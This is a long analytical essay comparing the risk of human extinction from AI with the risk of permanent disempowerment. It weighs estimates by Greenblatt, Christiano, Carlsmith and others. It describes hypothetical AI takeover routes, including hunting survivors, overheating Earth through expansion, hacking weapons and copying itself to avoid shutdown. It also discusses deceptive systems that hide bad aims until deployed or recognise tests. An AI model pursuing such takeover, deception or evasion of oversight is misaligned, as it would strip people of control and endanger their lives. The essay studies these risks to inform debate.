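The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, thinks the study was still too reassuring. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three familiar threats. A reader replied that anyone who makes this objection should describe at least one other strategy. The study can't establish that people are safe, because examining three methods doesn't show that every other method would fail. But an unnamed method is not much evidence of danger, and someone who relies on one should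 say why a capable AI would be likely to find it.

### Accidents and determined adversaries

The resilience argument is strongest against accidents and single catastrophes, such as an asteroid strike or a pandemic, because nothing is deliberately hunting the survivors or trying to reach people on isolated islands. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year. That record is useful evidence about volcanoes and asteroids, but very weak evidence about an intelligent opponent, because humans have never faced one more capable than themselves.

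Dispersal is a much better defense against a single disaster than against an opponent that keeps searching for survivors. Suppose that an AI has a 5 percent chance each year of finding and destroying any remaining group of the 80 in the earlier example. A given group then has only about a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a century (0.95¹⁰⁰), and the chance that all 80 are gone by then is about 62 percent. After two centuries it is more than 99 percent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out new groups that survivors might found.

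The tournament's question had an end date, which made killing everyone look harder. One team stressed how difficult it would be to kill some 8 billion people within 78 years, but an AI would not have to finish by then. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding extinction during a fixed period is different from avoiding it in the long run.

An adversary could also combine methods, or wait. According to The Sociable, the RAND team noted that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived the first one. This weakens the argument that the species would recover if a few thousand people survived. *Extinction of the human species* is more cautious about how much this matters, and describes total extinction as very hard to cause, even for several threats together. But it identifies losing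 control of a highly capable AI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has changed his view of the adversary but not of human resilience. In *p(doom)* (2023), he distinguished extinction from catastrophe, by which he meant an incident that kills perhaps 1 percent of people or more, or at least about 80 million of the world's 8 billion. He could imagine many ways for AI to contribute to a catastrophe, such as by setting off a chain of mistakes that ended in war. But he thought extinction would be hard to bring about even for someone who was trying, because they would have to kill every human in "every nook and cranny on earth".

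Marcus could not think of a convincing extinction scenario while sitting on his couch, but he did not claim that the risk was zero. He observed that people had once been unable to imagine heavier-than-air flight or nuclear weapons. A failure to imagine something is weak evidence that it cannot happen.

In May 2025, Marcus still thought extinction vanishingly unlikely, partly because he did not expect AI to be malicious any time soon. Two months later, he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. He worried that an exceptionally powerful and reckless person might spread poorly controlled AI and robots around the world. His example was Elon Musk, whose company xAI had just released Grok 4, a model that kept producing antisemitic and violent text.

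He still described humans as resourceful and as genetically and geographically diverse, and he was still betting on their survival. But he had reconsidered how likely it was that someone would create a sufficiently dangerous adversary, whether from malice or indifference. His post ends with a warning about "significant harm to the world", which could fall well short of extinction, so it isn't clear that all of the 3 percent refers to everyone dying. Even so, his change of mind shows a weakness in the resilience argument, since a person can keep every belief about human toughness and still raise the estimate because they expect a more dangerous adversary.

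### Survivors without power

The resilience argument does not cover who would govern the survivors. The villagers who make extinction so difficult do not run armies, power grids or governments today, and they would have no way to take power back from an AI. Marcus's threshold for catastrophe has the same limitation because it measures deaths, and AI systems could take permanent control without killing 1 percent of humanity, or even anyone.

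The Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquest usually requires few deaths. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or roughly 0.01 percent of the population. That figure excludes the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the surrender, but extinction would still require far more deaths, since even killing 99.99 percent of humanity might not end the species.

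The Rotterdam example does not show that a defeat would be permanent. Allied armies drove the Germans out in 1945, and although humanity would have no outside allies against an AI that controlled the whole world, people might find some other way to recover. One reader of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* defended RAND, saying that it had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction and that turning to loss of control shifted the goalposts. The example does change the subject if it is meant as a criticism of the RAND study, but it is a sound reason to treat extinction and loss of control as separate outcomes.

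A takeover would also make extinction easier. The Observatory points out that an AI with lasting control could kill people by any means and over any length of time. Such an AI would very likely control the key physical systems already, and it would no longer need to hide. If it could also maintain itself without human workers, the only item left on RAND's list would be the objective of killing everyone.

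## Whether humans would survive an AI takeover

An AI that already controlled the world could cause human extinction without aiming to. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares humans to orangutans, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests to use the land for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to treat the human habitat the same way, and they think everyone would die.

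Other people who worry about an AI takeover are much less sure that it would cause human extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2025 notes on the subject, puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent if misaligned AI systems take over. He also expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time, averaged over the ways it might go.

### How a takeover could kill people

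An AI might kill people to win power or keep it. Greenblatt thinks the death toll could range from almost no one to most of humanity. Weaker systems would have more reason to kill, because they would be less sure of winning while their opponents were alive. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. If there were more rogue systems, it would be more likely that at least one would gain from something like a pandemic.

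In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI could have reason to kill people even after it has won. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival, and getting rid of people may be easier than watching them forever. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in a comment on the essay. He thought even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, the motive is strongest early on, when the AI is only slightly ahead.

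An AI might also show restraint because it wants human allies during the transition. Human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population, which is part of why Greenblatt kept his estimate down. The comparison with coups is imperfect because a dictator usually needs people to rule over, and an AI might not.

An AI's industrial expansion could also make the Earth uninhabitable. In a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as described by the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, an AI called Sable builds more and more fusion plants until the Earth is too hot for people but still cool enough for factories. The oceans boil off as coolant, and eventually all of the planet's matter goes into factories, solar panels and computers. An AI could also freeze the Earth by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, but Christiano thought a climate ruined by rapid industrialization was more important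 and more plausible.

An AI that overheated the planet would kill even the last herders and islanders without having to find them, so the resilience argument doesn't apply. Runaway industry could overheat the planet as a by-product, with the same effect as the malicious geoengineering that RAND considered. But this would require far more industry than exists today, and AI systems that kept building it on Earth regardless of what happened to people.

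Finally, an AI might actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training data, so a system might end up with odd preferences about them, such as wanting to alter them into something it liked better. Someone else might also pay it to harm people as a way of making a threat. An AI with such a wish would have a reason to search every jungle and island for survivors. Greenblatt thinks this wish is unlikely, partly because a system that reflected on its aims would probably settle on ones less specific than the condition of the people who happen to be alive.

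### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt begins with expansion. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AI systems in charge would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. So the chance that they have the motive and that it suffices is

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70 percent.

He then allows for perhaps a 30 percent chance that the systems would care much more than slightly, which reduces the 20 percent to about 15. Some systems may also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, and within that a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

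He adds a 4 percent chance of extinction because the AI actively wants it. He also gives a 5 percent chance that the takeover itself causes extinction if expansion does not. The estimates add up to about 24 percent, or slightly less allowing for overlap, and he rounds the total to 25 percent.

For expected deaths he takes the 25 percent of cases in which everyone dies and adds the deaths in the other 75 percent, where he thinks about 35 percent of people would die on average:

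0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

That is an average over very different outcomes, including some in which everyone dies and others in which almost nobody does. It does not mean that a takeover would probably kill about half of humanity.

Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, but gives it only a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. This fits the resilience argument, but most of the extinction risk he estimates comes from expansion, which that argument doesn't cover.

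### What it would cost to spare people

The main disadvantage to an AI of keeping people alive would be delay. An AI with the goal of spreading through the universe would reach fewer galaxies if it started late, because the expansion of space is steadily carrying distant ones out of reach. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's growth by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the resulting loss would be well under a billionth of everything AI systems could eventually reach.

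With that share of its resources, the AI might only keep people in shelters while it boiled the oceans. Leaving the Earth habitable would take more, though Greenblatt thinks probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that superintelligences would not spare the Earth just because doing so would take little of their energy. He is answering people who think they would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. If an AI enclosed the Sun in collectors, leaving a hole for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the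 businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but his wealth is no reason to expect that he will.

Yudkowsky also does not think people could pay for the sunlight. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a standard result in economics, shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But it assumes that both countries continue to exist. After cars arrived, horses were still sent to glue factories when their work was worth less than the cost of their hay. An AI could likewise get more from using the sunlight itself than from anything people could make with it.

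Yudkowsky and Greenblatt both think sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of the Sun's output, which Yudkowsky puts at about half a billionth. Yudkowsky denies that an AI would want to spare humans, but he says he is refuting only the argument from the size of the solar system. He adds that an AI that did want to keep humans alive would not need a large solar system, since a human body runs on about 100 watts and all of humanity on about 800 gigawatts.

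Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all of the Sun's energy. His answer is that companies profit from systems that persist with hard problems, so they will keep building more persistent ones. In one 2024 test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer and retrieve a file, but the computer had failed to start. o1 found a way to start it and retrieved the file. This is decent evidence that training can produce persistence within a task, but weak evidence that an AI would have wants that no amount of energy could satisfy. Yudkowsky has more theoretical reasons for expecting such wants. One is that even a lazy AI might build a successor that was not lazy.

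### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Greenblatt argues that an AI might keep people alive because it cares about them to some extent, or because someone else might reward it for doing so. For example, it might meet aliens who cared about humans and would give it something in return. He also includes "acausal trade", in which parties who can't communicate cooperate because each can predict how the other will reason. When a reader asked how much of his optimism depended on trade, he guessed about 60 percent, with the other 40 percent coming from the AI's own concern.

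Most of the evidence that an AI might care about humans comes from how humans themselves behave. Christiano observed that most human societies would spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of aims, such as preserving the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. Many people are at least a little kind to other species, even though evolution did not select for this. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay which argues that humans will probably survive without power, adds that developers train AI on human writing. This might give a system roughly the attitude toward humans that people would have toward a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

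In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's slight concern for people would protect them only if it were exactly the right kind of concern. They guess that the human tendency to pick up values from others is a quirk of the species, perhaps related to peer pressure and tribal ancestry. Even if AI systems shared it, their other preferences would distort whatever concern for people they picked up. An AI might grant every human wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might edit people into a form it preferred, or decide that nearly all life forms count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

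These examples support the claim of permanent disempowerment better than the claim of extinction. In another, an AI governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, which is bleak, but people are still alive. The comparison with orangutans has the same weakness. People have taken much of their habitat, but orangutans still exist, and some people pay to protect them. Soares himself says that horses survived the car because some people like having them around.

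Part of the disagreement is over what counts as death. Soares, who posts as So8res, replied to Greenblatt that a rogue superintelligence would at best leave humans as "something like zoo animals". He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but if it replaced people with an improved copy, he would say it had killed them. He also expects that most ways of storing people to sell to aliens would involve a step most people would call death. Greenblatt also counts drastic changes without consent as death, so the two are closer on this than their conclusions suggest. But Greenblatt still expects some humans to survive in the ordinary sense after most takeovers.

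One commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted his framework but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. That included about 1 percent for concern that came from training, another 1 percent for trade with humans elsewhere who had kept control of their AI, and 5 to 10 percent for trade with aliens. The first figure is low because developers who knew how to make an AI care about people lastingly would probably have prevented a takeover. A takeover is therefore evidence that they failed, and we should expect less concern from an AI that has taken over than from AI systems in general.

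That is a good reason to lower the estimate, but it doesn't show by how much. An AI might care enough about people not to exterminate them, but not enough to let them stay in charge.

### When slight concern would not be enough

An AI could have some concern for people and still let them die. Greenblatt discusses several ways this might happen.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued results this month far more than results in a million years, a month's delay could make it lose much more than a billionth of what it wanted. But impatience would also make a takeover less attractive, since much of the reward would come later, and it would make the AI more willing to accept a deal with humans.

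An AI that took over might have rivals. Suppose that two equally large AI systems are competing and each doubles its industry every month. If one stops growing for a month to build shelters for humans, its share of the total falls from a half to a third. The delay would barely affect AI systems as a group, but it could be ruinous for the one that makes it. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of an AI's indifference to humans. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. Rivals could also agree to share the delay, if they trust one another to do it.

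The AI might also never get around to sparing humans. People and organizations are bad at pursuing very small aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims take few resources. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Arnault, who could spend $77 on random things about 2 billion times before running out of money and would still probably never buy any particular thing. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely in a very capable AI.

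It is also unclear what "slight" means. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. An AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still prefer four more galaxies to the humans. Greenblatt replied that he meant a stronger preference, one that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of its resources for people, however much that came to. This makes the 85 percent harder to accept, because a mild preference for having humans around would not be enough.

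### How much of the estimate is guesswork

The argument about expansion follows from its assumptions. If AI systems had all the power, no reason to keep people alive, and an industry that grew without limit, people would die wherever they lived. The estimate that sparing them would take few resources is also reasonably well supported, though it depends on how fast AI systems could build shelters and how patient they were. The probabilities are much less well supported.

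| Step in Greenblatt's calculation | His estimate, given takeover | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems have at least a slight motive to spare people | 85% | The example of humans, and speculation about aliens and trade |
| A slight motive is not enough | 20%, later 15% | Plausible ways to fail, but no way to tell how common they are |
| Expansion kills everyone | 15% | Partly the steps above, partly judgment |
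| The AI kills everyone because it wants to | 4% | Judgment |
| The takeover kills everyone, if expansion does not | 5% | Judgment, with some help from the history of coups |

The result depends heavily on the 85 percent figure. Replacing only that figure with the commenter's 10 to 15 percent lowers the chance that slight concern exists and is enough to spare people from about 70 percent to between 8 and 12 percent. Greenblatt accepts that all-powerful AI systems with no motive to spare people would end up killing everyone, so the commenter's figures would make extinction roughly 85 to 90 percent likely.

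MIRI's view is close to that end of the range. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That figure includes the chance that no takeover happens, so if MIRI thinks extinction would almost certainly come through a takeover, its estimate of extinction *given* a takeover must be at least as high.

Greenblatt's estimates have changed considerably. In the discussion under Soares's essay, he first gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which implies a 33 percent chance of extinction. He later lowered the chance of more than 99 percent dying to about 20 percent, so the chance of extinction could be no higher than that. In his 2025 notes, which he calls low-effort and very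 speculative, he put the chance of extinction at 25 percent. It is reasonable to revise such an estimate, but changes this large are a reason not to treat 25 percent as a measurement.

In 2023, Christiano estimated the chances of takeover and death separately. He gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover: 15 percent by systems that humans build and 7 percent by smarter systems that those systems build later. He gave an 11 percent chance that most humans would die because of a takeover within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Dividing 11 by 22 gives a 50 percent chance that most humans die if there is a takeover, which agrees with his comment to Soares that billions of deaths were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance."

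Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so his figure implies only that he should put the chance of extinction over the same period at 50 percent or less. He thought the world was fairly robust against extinction, though not against takeover. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day, and that only the 15 percent had much to do with his work.

Christiano and Greenblatt both say the answer matters little to what they would do about AI, because they consider a takeover unacceptable even if most people survive it. This may be why neither has studied the question in much depth. Soares said he had not thought about it much either. Their estimates show that people can take an AI takeover seriously and still doubt that everyone would die, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely extinction would be.

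### Extinction long after the takeover

The probability of extinction also depends on the period considered. Greenblatt allows 300 years, while Christiano's estimate of deaths covers only the first ten years of powerful AI. In the early years, an AI might spare people because it still needed them to run its power stations or wanted them as allies, but both reasons could disappear once it had enough robots. An AI might also let everyone live out a normal life but prevent them from having children, in which case humanity would go extinct in little more than a century without any violent deaths.

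Even a small annual risk would eventually add up to a large one if the danger never faded. If humans living under AI control faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the cumulative chance would be about 1 percent after 10 years, 26 percent after 300 and 63 percent after 1,000. Two people who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and 63 percent could therefore agree about the annual risk and differ only in the period they had in mind.

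The risk of extinction might instead be greatest at the start. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* places most of it in the transition, before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage. After that, humans would be no threat, and keeping them alive would take almost no resources. If the risk were 2 percent a year in the first decade and halved in each decade after that, the cumulative risk would reach 18 percent after ten years but never exceed about 33 percent.

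For the risk to fade like this, the AI systems would have to keep their slight concern for people through every change in themselves and their successors. The essay assumes that the systems would be competent enough to prevent their values from drifting. One reader called this arrangement very fragile, because humans would die out, quickly or slowly, if they became even slightly less valuable to the AI than some other use of the same resources. People who had permanently lost control could not prevent this.

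## How much disbelief remains when the claim is disempowerment

Anyone who thinks some humans might survive an AI takeover must think a takeover is more likely than extinction caused by one. The gap between the two estimates grows with their confidence that people would survive. For many skeptics the gap is small, because an extinction estimate close to zero also keeps their takeover estimate close to zero.

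### The most that dropping extinction can add

Let D stand for an AI takeover and E for human extinction caused by AI. One way for E to come about is that a takeover happens and then leads to everyone's death, so E is at least as probable as that sequence:

P(D) × P(E given D) ≤ P(E)

Dividing both sides by P(E given D) gives the highest probability of a takeover that a person can consistently accept:

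P(D) ≤ P(E) / P(E given D)

Suppose a skeptic puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1 percent and accepts Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would have a 25 percent chance of causing it. She can then give a takeover a probability of at most 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 percent. She is 99.9 percent sure that AI will not kill everyone, and she must be at least 99.6 percent sure that it will not take over. A proponent who argues for takeover instead of extinction is therefore making a claim she finds at most 0.3 percentage points more probable.

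If she puts the chance of a takeover at 10 percent and keeps extinction at 0.1 percent, she has to put the chance of extinction given a takeover at 1 percent at most. The table shows this limit for other combinations.

| Chance of extinction if AI takes over | Highest chance of takeover for someone who puts extinction at 0.1% | Highest chance of takeover for someone who puts extinction at 1% |
|---|---|---|
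| 1% | 10% | No limit |
| 5% | 2% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 1.1% |

These are upper limits. If she attributes half of her 0.1 percent to terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen, only 0.05 percent is left for takeovers, and the limit falls from 0.4 percent to 0.2 percent.

To put the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at only one percent, a skeptic would need to be almost certain that the AI systems would either care enough to keep some people alive or never expand far enough to make the planet uninhabitable.

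The inequality leaves open which of her beliefs she should change. If a takeover seems 10 percent likely to her on reflection, and she still accepts the 25 percent, she must raise her probability of extinction to at least 2.5 percent, which is 25 times her original figure. Considering the milder claim can therefore lead someone back to the stronger one. She could also make a Moorean shift and reject the 10 percent because of what it implies.

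The figures must also cover the same period. Greenblatt's 25 percent covers 300 years, whereas a skeptic's 0.1 percent might be a forecast for 2100. If she thinks only 5 percent of takeovers would have killed everyone by 2100, she can put the chance of a takeover by then as high as 2 percent. But if she puts it at 2 percent, and the 25 percent still applies over the longer period, she must put the chance of eventual extinction at 0.5 percent or more.

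Restating the claim as disempowerment therefore helps most with skeptics who think a takeover would almost never kill everyone. Other skeptics who are nearly certain that AI won't cause extinction must also doubt that it will take over, so their main objection is to an earlier step in the argument.

One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is an example of someone whose doubts come earlier. The reviewer puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill *or disempower* everyone at 2.6 percent, by multiplying five estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed:

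- a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents;
- a 30 percent chance that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned;
- a 30 percent chance that more sophisticated methods fail too;
- a 40 percent chance that no near miss leads people to shut the technology down;
- an 80 percent chance that the AI is able to kill or otherwise disempower everyone.

The reviewer's 2.6 percent estimate already includes disempowerment, so a proponent can't raise it by switching to that claim. Even if the reviewer became certain that the AI would be able to disempower humanity, the total would rise only to 3.2 percent. Most of the reviewer's doubt is about whether alignment would fail, which the two alignment estimates together give a 9 percent chance. The reviewer doesn't find 2.6 percent reassuring, and assigns about another 8 percent to other ways AI could cause extinction or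 permanent disempowerment.

### The premises that both claims need

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six premises about what happens by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they could do with power over people.

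| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | All premises so far | Does the extinction argument share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable price | 65% | 65% | Yes |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | Yes |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Yes |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Yes |
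| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Yes |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | No |

An argument for extinction through takeover replaces the last premise with the claim that the AI systems would kill everyone. If that step gets Greenblatt's 25 percent, Carlsmith's other figures put extinction at about 1.4 percent. Suppose a skeptic agrees with Carlsmith about everything except the third premise, to which she gives 1 percent because she expects engineers to make AI safe. Her figure for disempowerment is about 0.14 percent, so it would make little difference to her whether a proponent was defending extinction or disempowerment.

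Carlsmith didn't put much weight on his exact numbers. Using low and high values for the premises, he got overall probabilities from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In 2022 he raised his central estimate to more than 10 percent. If someone now regards the first two premises as settled and sets both to 100 percent, Carlsmith's other estimates imply about a 10 percent chance of disempowerment.

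Those two premises have become easier to believe. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Later that year, METR examined whether Anthropic's models could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it judged the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This evidence concerns ability and incentives, and leaves open whether such systems would seek power or succeed in taking it.

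Another philosopher sets out a five-step argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. First, people will be able to build AI that could do this. Second, if they can build it, they will. Third, if they build it, some of it will be misaligned. Fourth, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. Fifth, if it tries, it will succeed. An argument for extinction can use the same five steps and add a sixth, that the AI would kill everyone.

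The last of the five steps is almost true by definition, because the argument counts an AI as able to disempower humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. A skeptic who thinks humans would win must therefore object to the first step, whereas in Carlsmith's version she would object to the fifth premise. The philosopher also regards extinction as the most likely form of disempowerment, since killing everyone would be a simple way for an AI to stop people from interfering. A reader who accepts that judgment gains almost nothing from the restatement, as the last row of the first table shows.

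### Whether AI would want power

AI might remain a tool, with no plans of its own. Carlsmith put the chance that his second premise was false at 20 percent, mostly because of this possibility. Perhaps collections of specialized systems could do most of the work people want done without any of them planning ahead or understanding much about power. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, includes the related objection that people already use software far better than they are at particular tasks and haven't lost power to it, even where it makes many decisions for them. They can also switch to a competitor if a product proves untrustworthy.

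That record is reassuring about software that carries out a fixed task, but it is much weaker evidence about agents, which choose their own steps toward a goal. The companies in METR's pilot study were already using agents. Specialized tools will probably remain common, but the objection works only if people stop building capable agents or control them so closely that they are tools in practice.

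Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that there will be agents, and asks what they would want. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
3. They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity is permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the second doesn't follow from it. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might also have aims that restrain one another. Evidence of slight misalignment doesn't establish the third claim either. A system that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but that wouldn't be a reason to expect it to conquer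 the world.

Thorstad also thinks that standard examples of misaligned AI rely on systems much cruder than today's. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

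His test is good evidence that a language model can understand an instruction without taking it absurdly literally, but weaker evidence of what a much more capable system would do with real power. Carlsmith points out that a capable system with bad aims would know which answers people wanted, and would have a reason to give them until it was in use. A system could also understand morality without caring about it. Thorstad's demand for a better argument is fair, but AI systems could still seek total power even if no one has proved that they would.

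If Thorstad is right, AI systems are unlikely to disempower humanity at all, so the objection applies as strongly to disempowerment as to extinction.

Developers' own tests provide some evidence about present systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations. The limitations it lists include that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

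Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This supports doubts that the AI of mid-2026 could take over, but it gives much less support to the view that far more capable systems will be safe, because the main reason for reassurance weakens as AI improves.

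### Whether AI could take power

A brilliant AI might still lack the physical means to take over. Carlsmith lists much of what it could need, including computing power, money, automated factories, laboratories, human workers and weapons. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, some research requires slow physical experiments, and large projects are hard to hide. An AI that outperforms the best individual might also not outperform the best organizations, which would have advanced technology and perhaps well-behaved AI of their own. The reviewer who arrived at 2.6 percent argues that John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century, could not have taken over the world, especially if he had been only a mind connected to a computer.

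But unlike von Neumann, an AI system can run as many copies of itself as it has computers for. It might not have to build factories if companies and governments had already automated theirs and put AI in charge. It could pay people to work for it, or persuade or threaten them. Carlsmith notes that it could gain power mainly by peaceful means, selling goods and services that people value.

An AI's limited physical power is a good reason to expect a takeover to be slower and easier to resist. It is an even stronger reason to doubt extinction, since an AI that still needed human technicians would have to keep them alive. Changing the claim from extinction to disempowerment therefore removes only part of this doubt.

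People might also use the extra time to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues set out this objection as an argument about checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have dangerous weapons, and fail to switch it off. Since people could stop at any of these steps, the argument goes, they can prevent the catastrophe. Steven Pinker similarly says that the way to deal with an all-powerful and malevolent computer is not to build one.

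The argument shows at most that people *could* prevent a catastrophe, but a skeptic needs to show that they probably would. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection. A superintelligence could get resources by trading on financial markets and hack into weapons systems. It could store copies of itself in many places, or become so involved in running power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

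They find the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but people would have to recognize that a system would be dangerous and then agree not to build it. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but none of the leading companies paused.

Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", smaller accidents in which weak systems seek power in ways that people notice and can stop. These might make agreement easier, but he doubts that they will be enough. Developers might correct the behavior they saw without correcting its cause. For example, punishing a system for lying might teach it to tell only lies that nobody would catch. More capable systems would also be better at judging which attempts would fail, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grew. And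 some developers might go ahead even if everyone knew the risk. Climate change is still getting worse, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

Other precedents are more encouraging. Nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. The reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites the reaction to Chernobyl as a reason to expect that a sufficiently frightening near miss would lead people to shut dangerous AI down, and gives this a 60 percent chance if earlier safeguards have failed. At 90 percent, the reviewer's total would fall from 2.6 to about 0.6 percent, and at 20 percent it would rise to 5.2 percent. No such accident has happened, so there isn't enough evidence to choose confidently between these figures.

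Finally, greater ability might not bring dominance. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not obviously dominate them. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees and mice. Humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to communication, tools and knowledge passed down through generations.

These examples count against the rule that the cleverer species always wins, but they are less reassuring about AI. If culture and cooperation made humans dominant, AI might have those advantages too. AI systems already learn from the written record of human knowledge, and copies of one system may be able to share information and coordinate better than groups of people can.

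Relations between countries are a closer comparison. AI Impacts notes that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without exterminating them, and that most colonized countries eventually became independent. Survival under foreign rule is a reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but not that it would take control. Independence is a reason to doubt that disempowerment would be permanent, but colonized peoples could learn to use their rulers' technology, and humans might not be able to catch up with AI that way.

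### Losing control without a takeover

Humans might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary to them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies therefore need people to make their products and to buy them.

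If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would depend less on people. A company that insisted on human supervision would lose business to one that didn't. Workers would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. Governments would collect taxes from AI companies rather than citizens, and could replace soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

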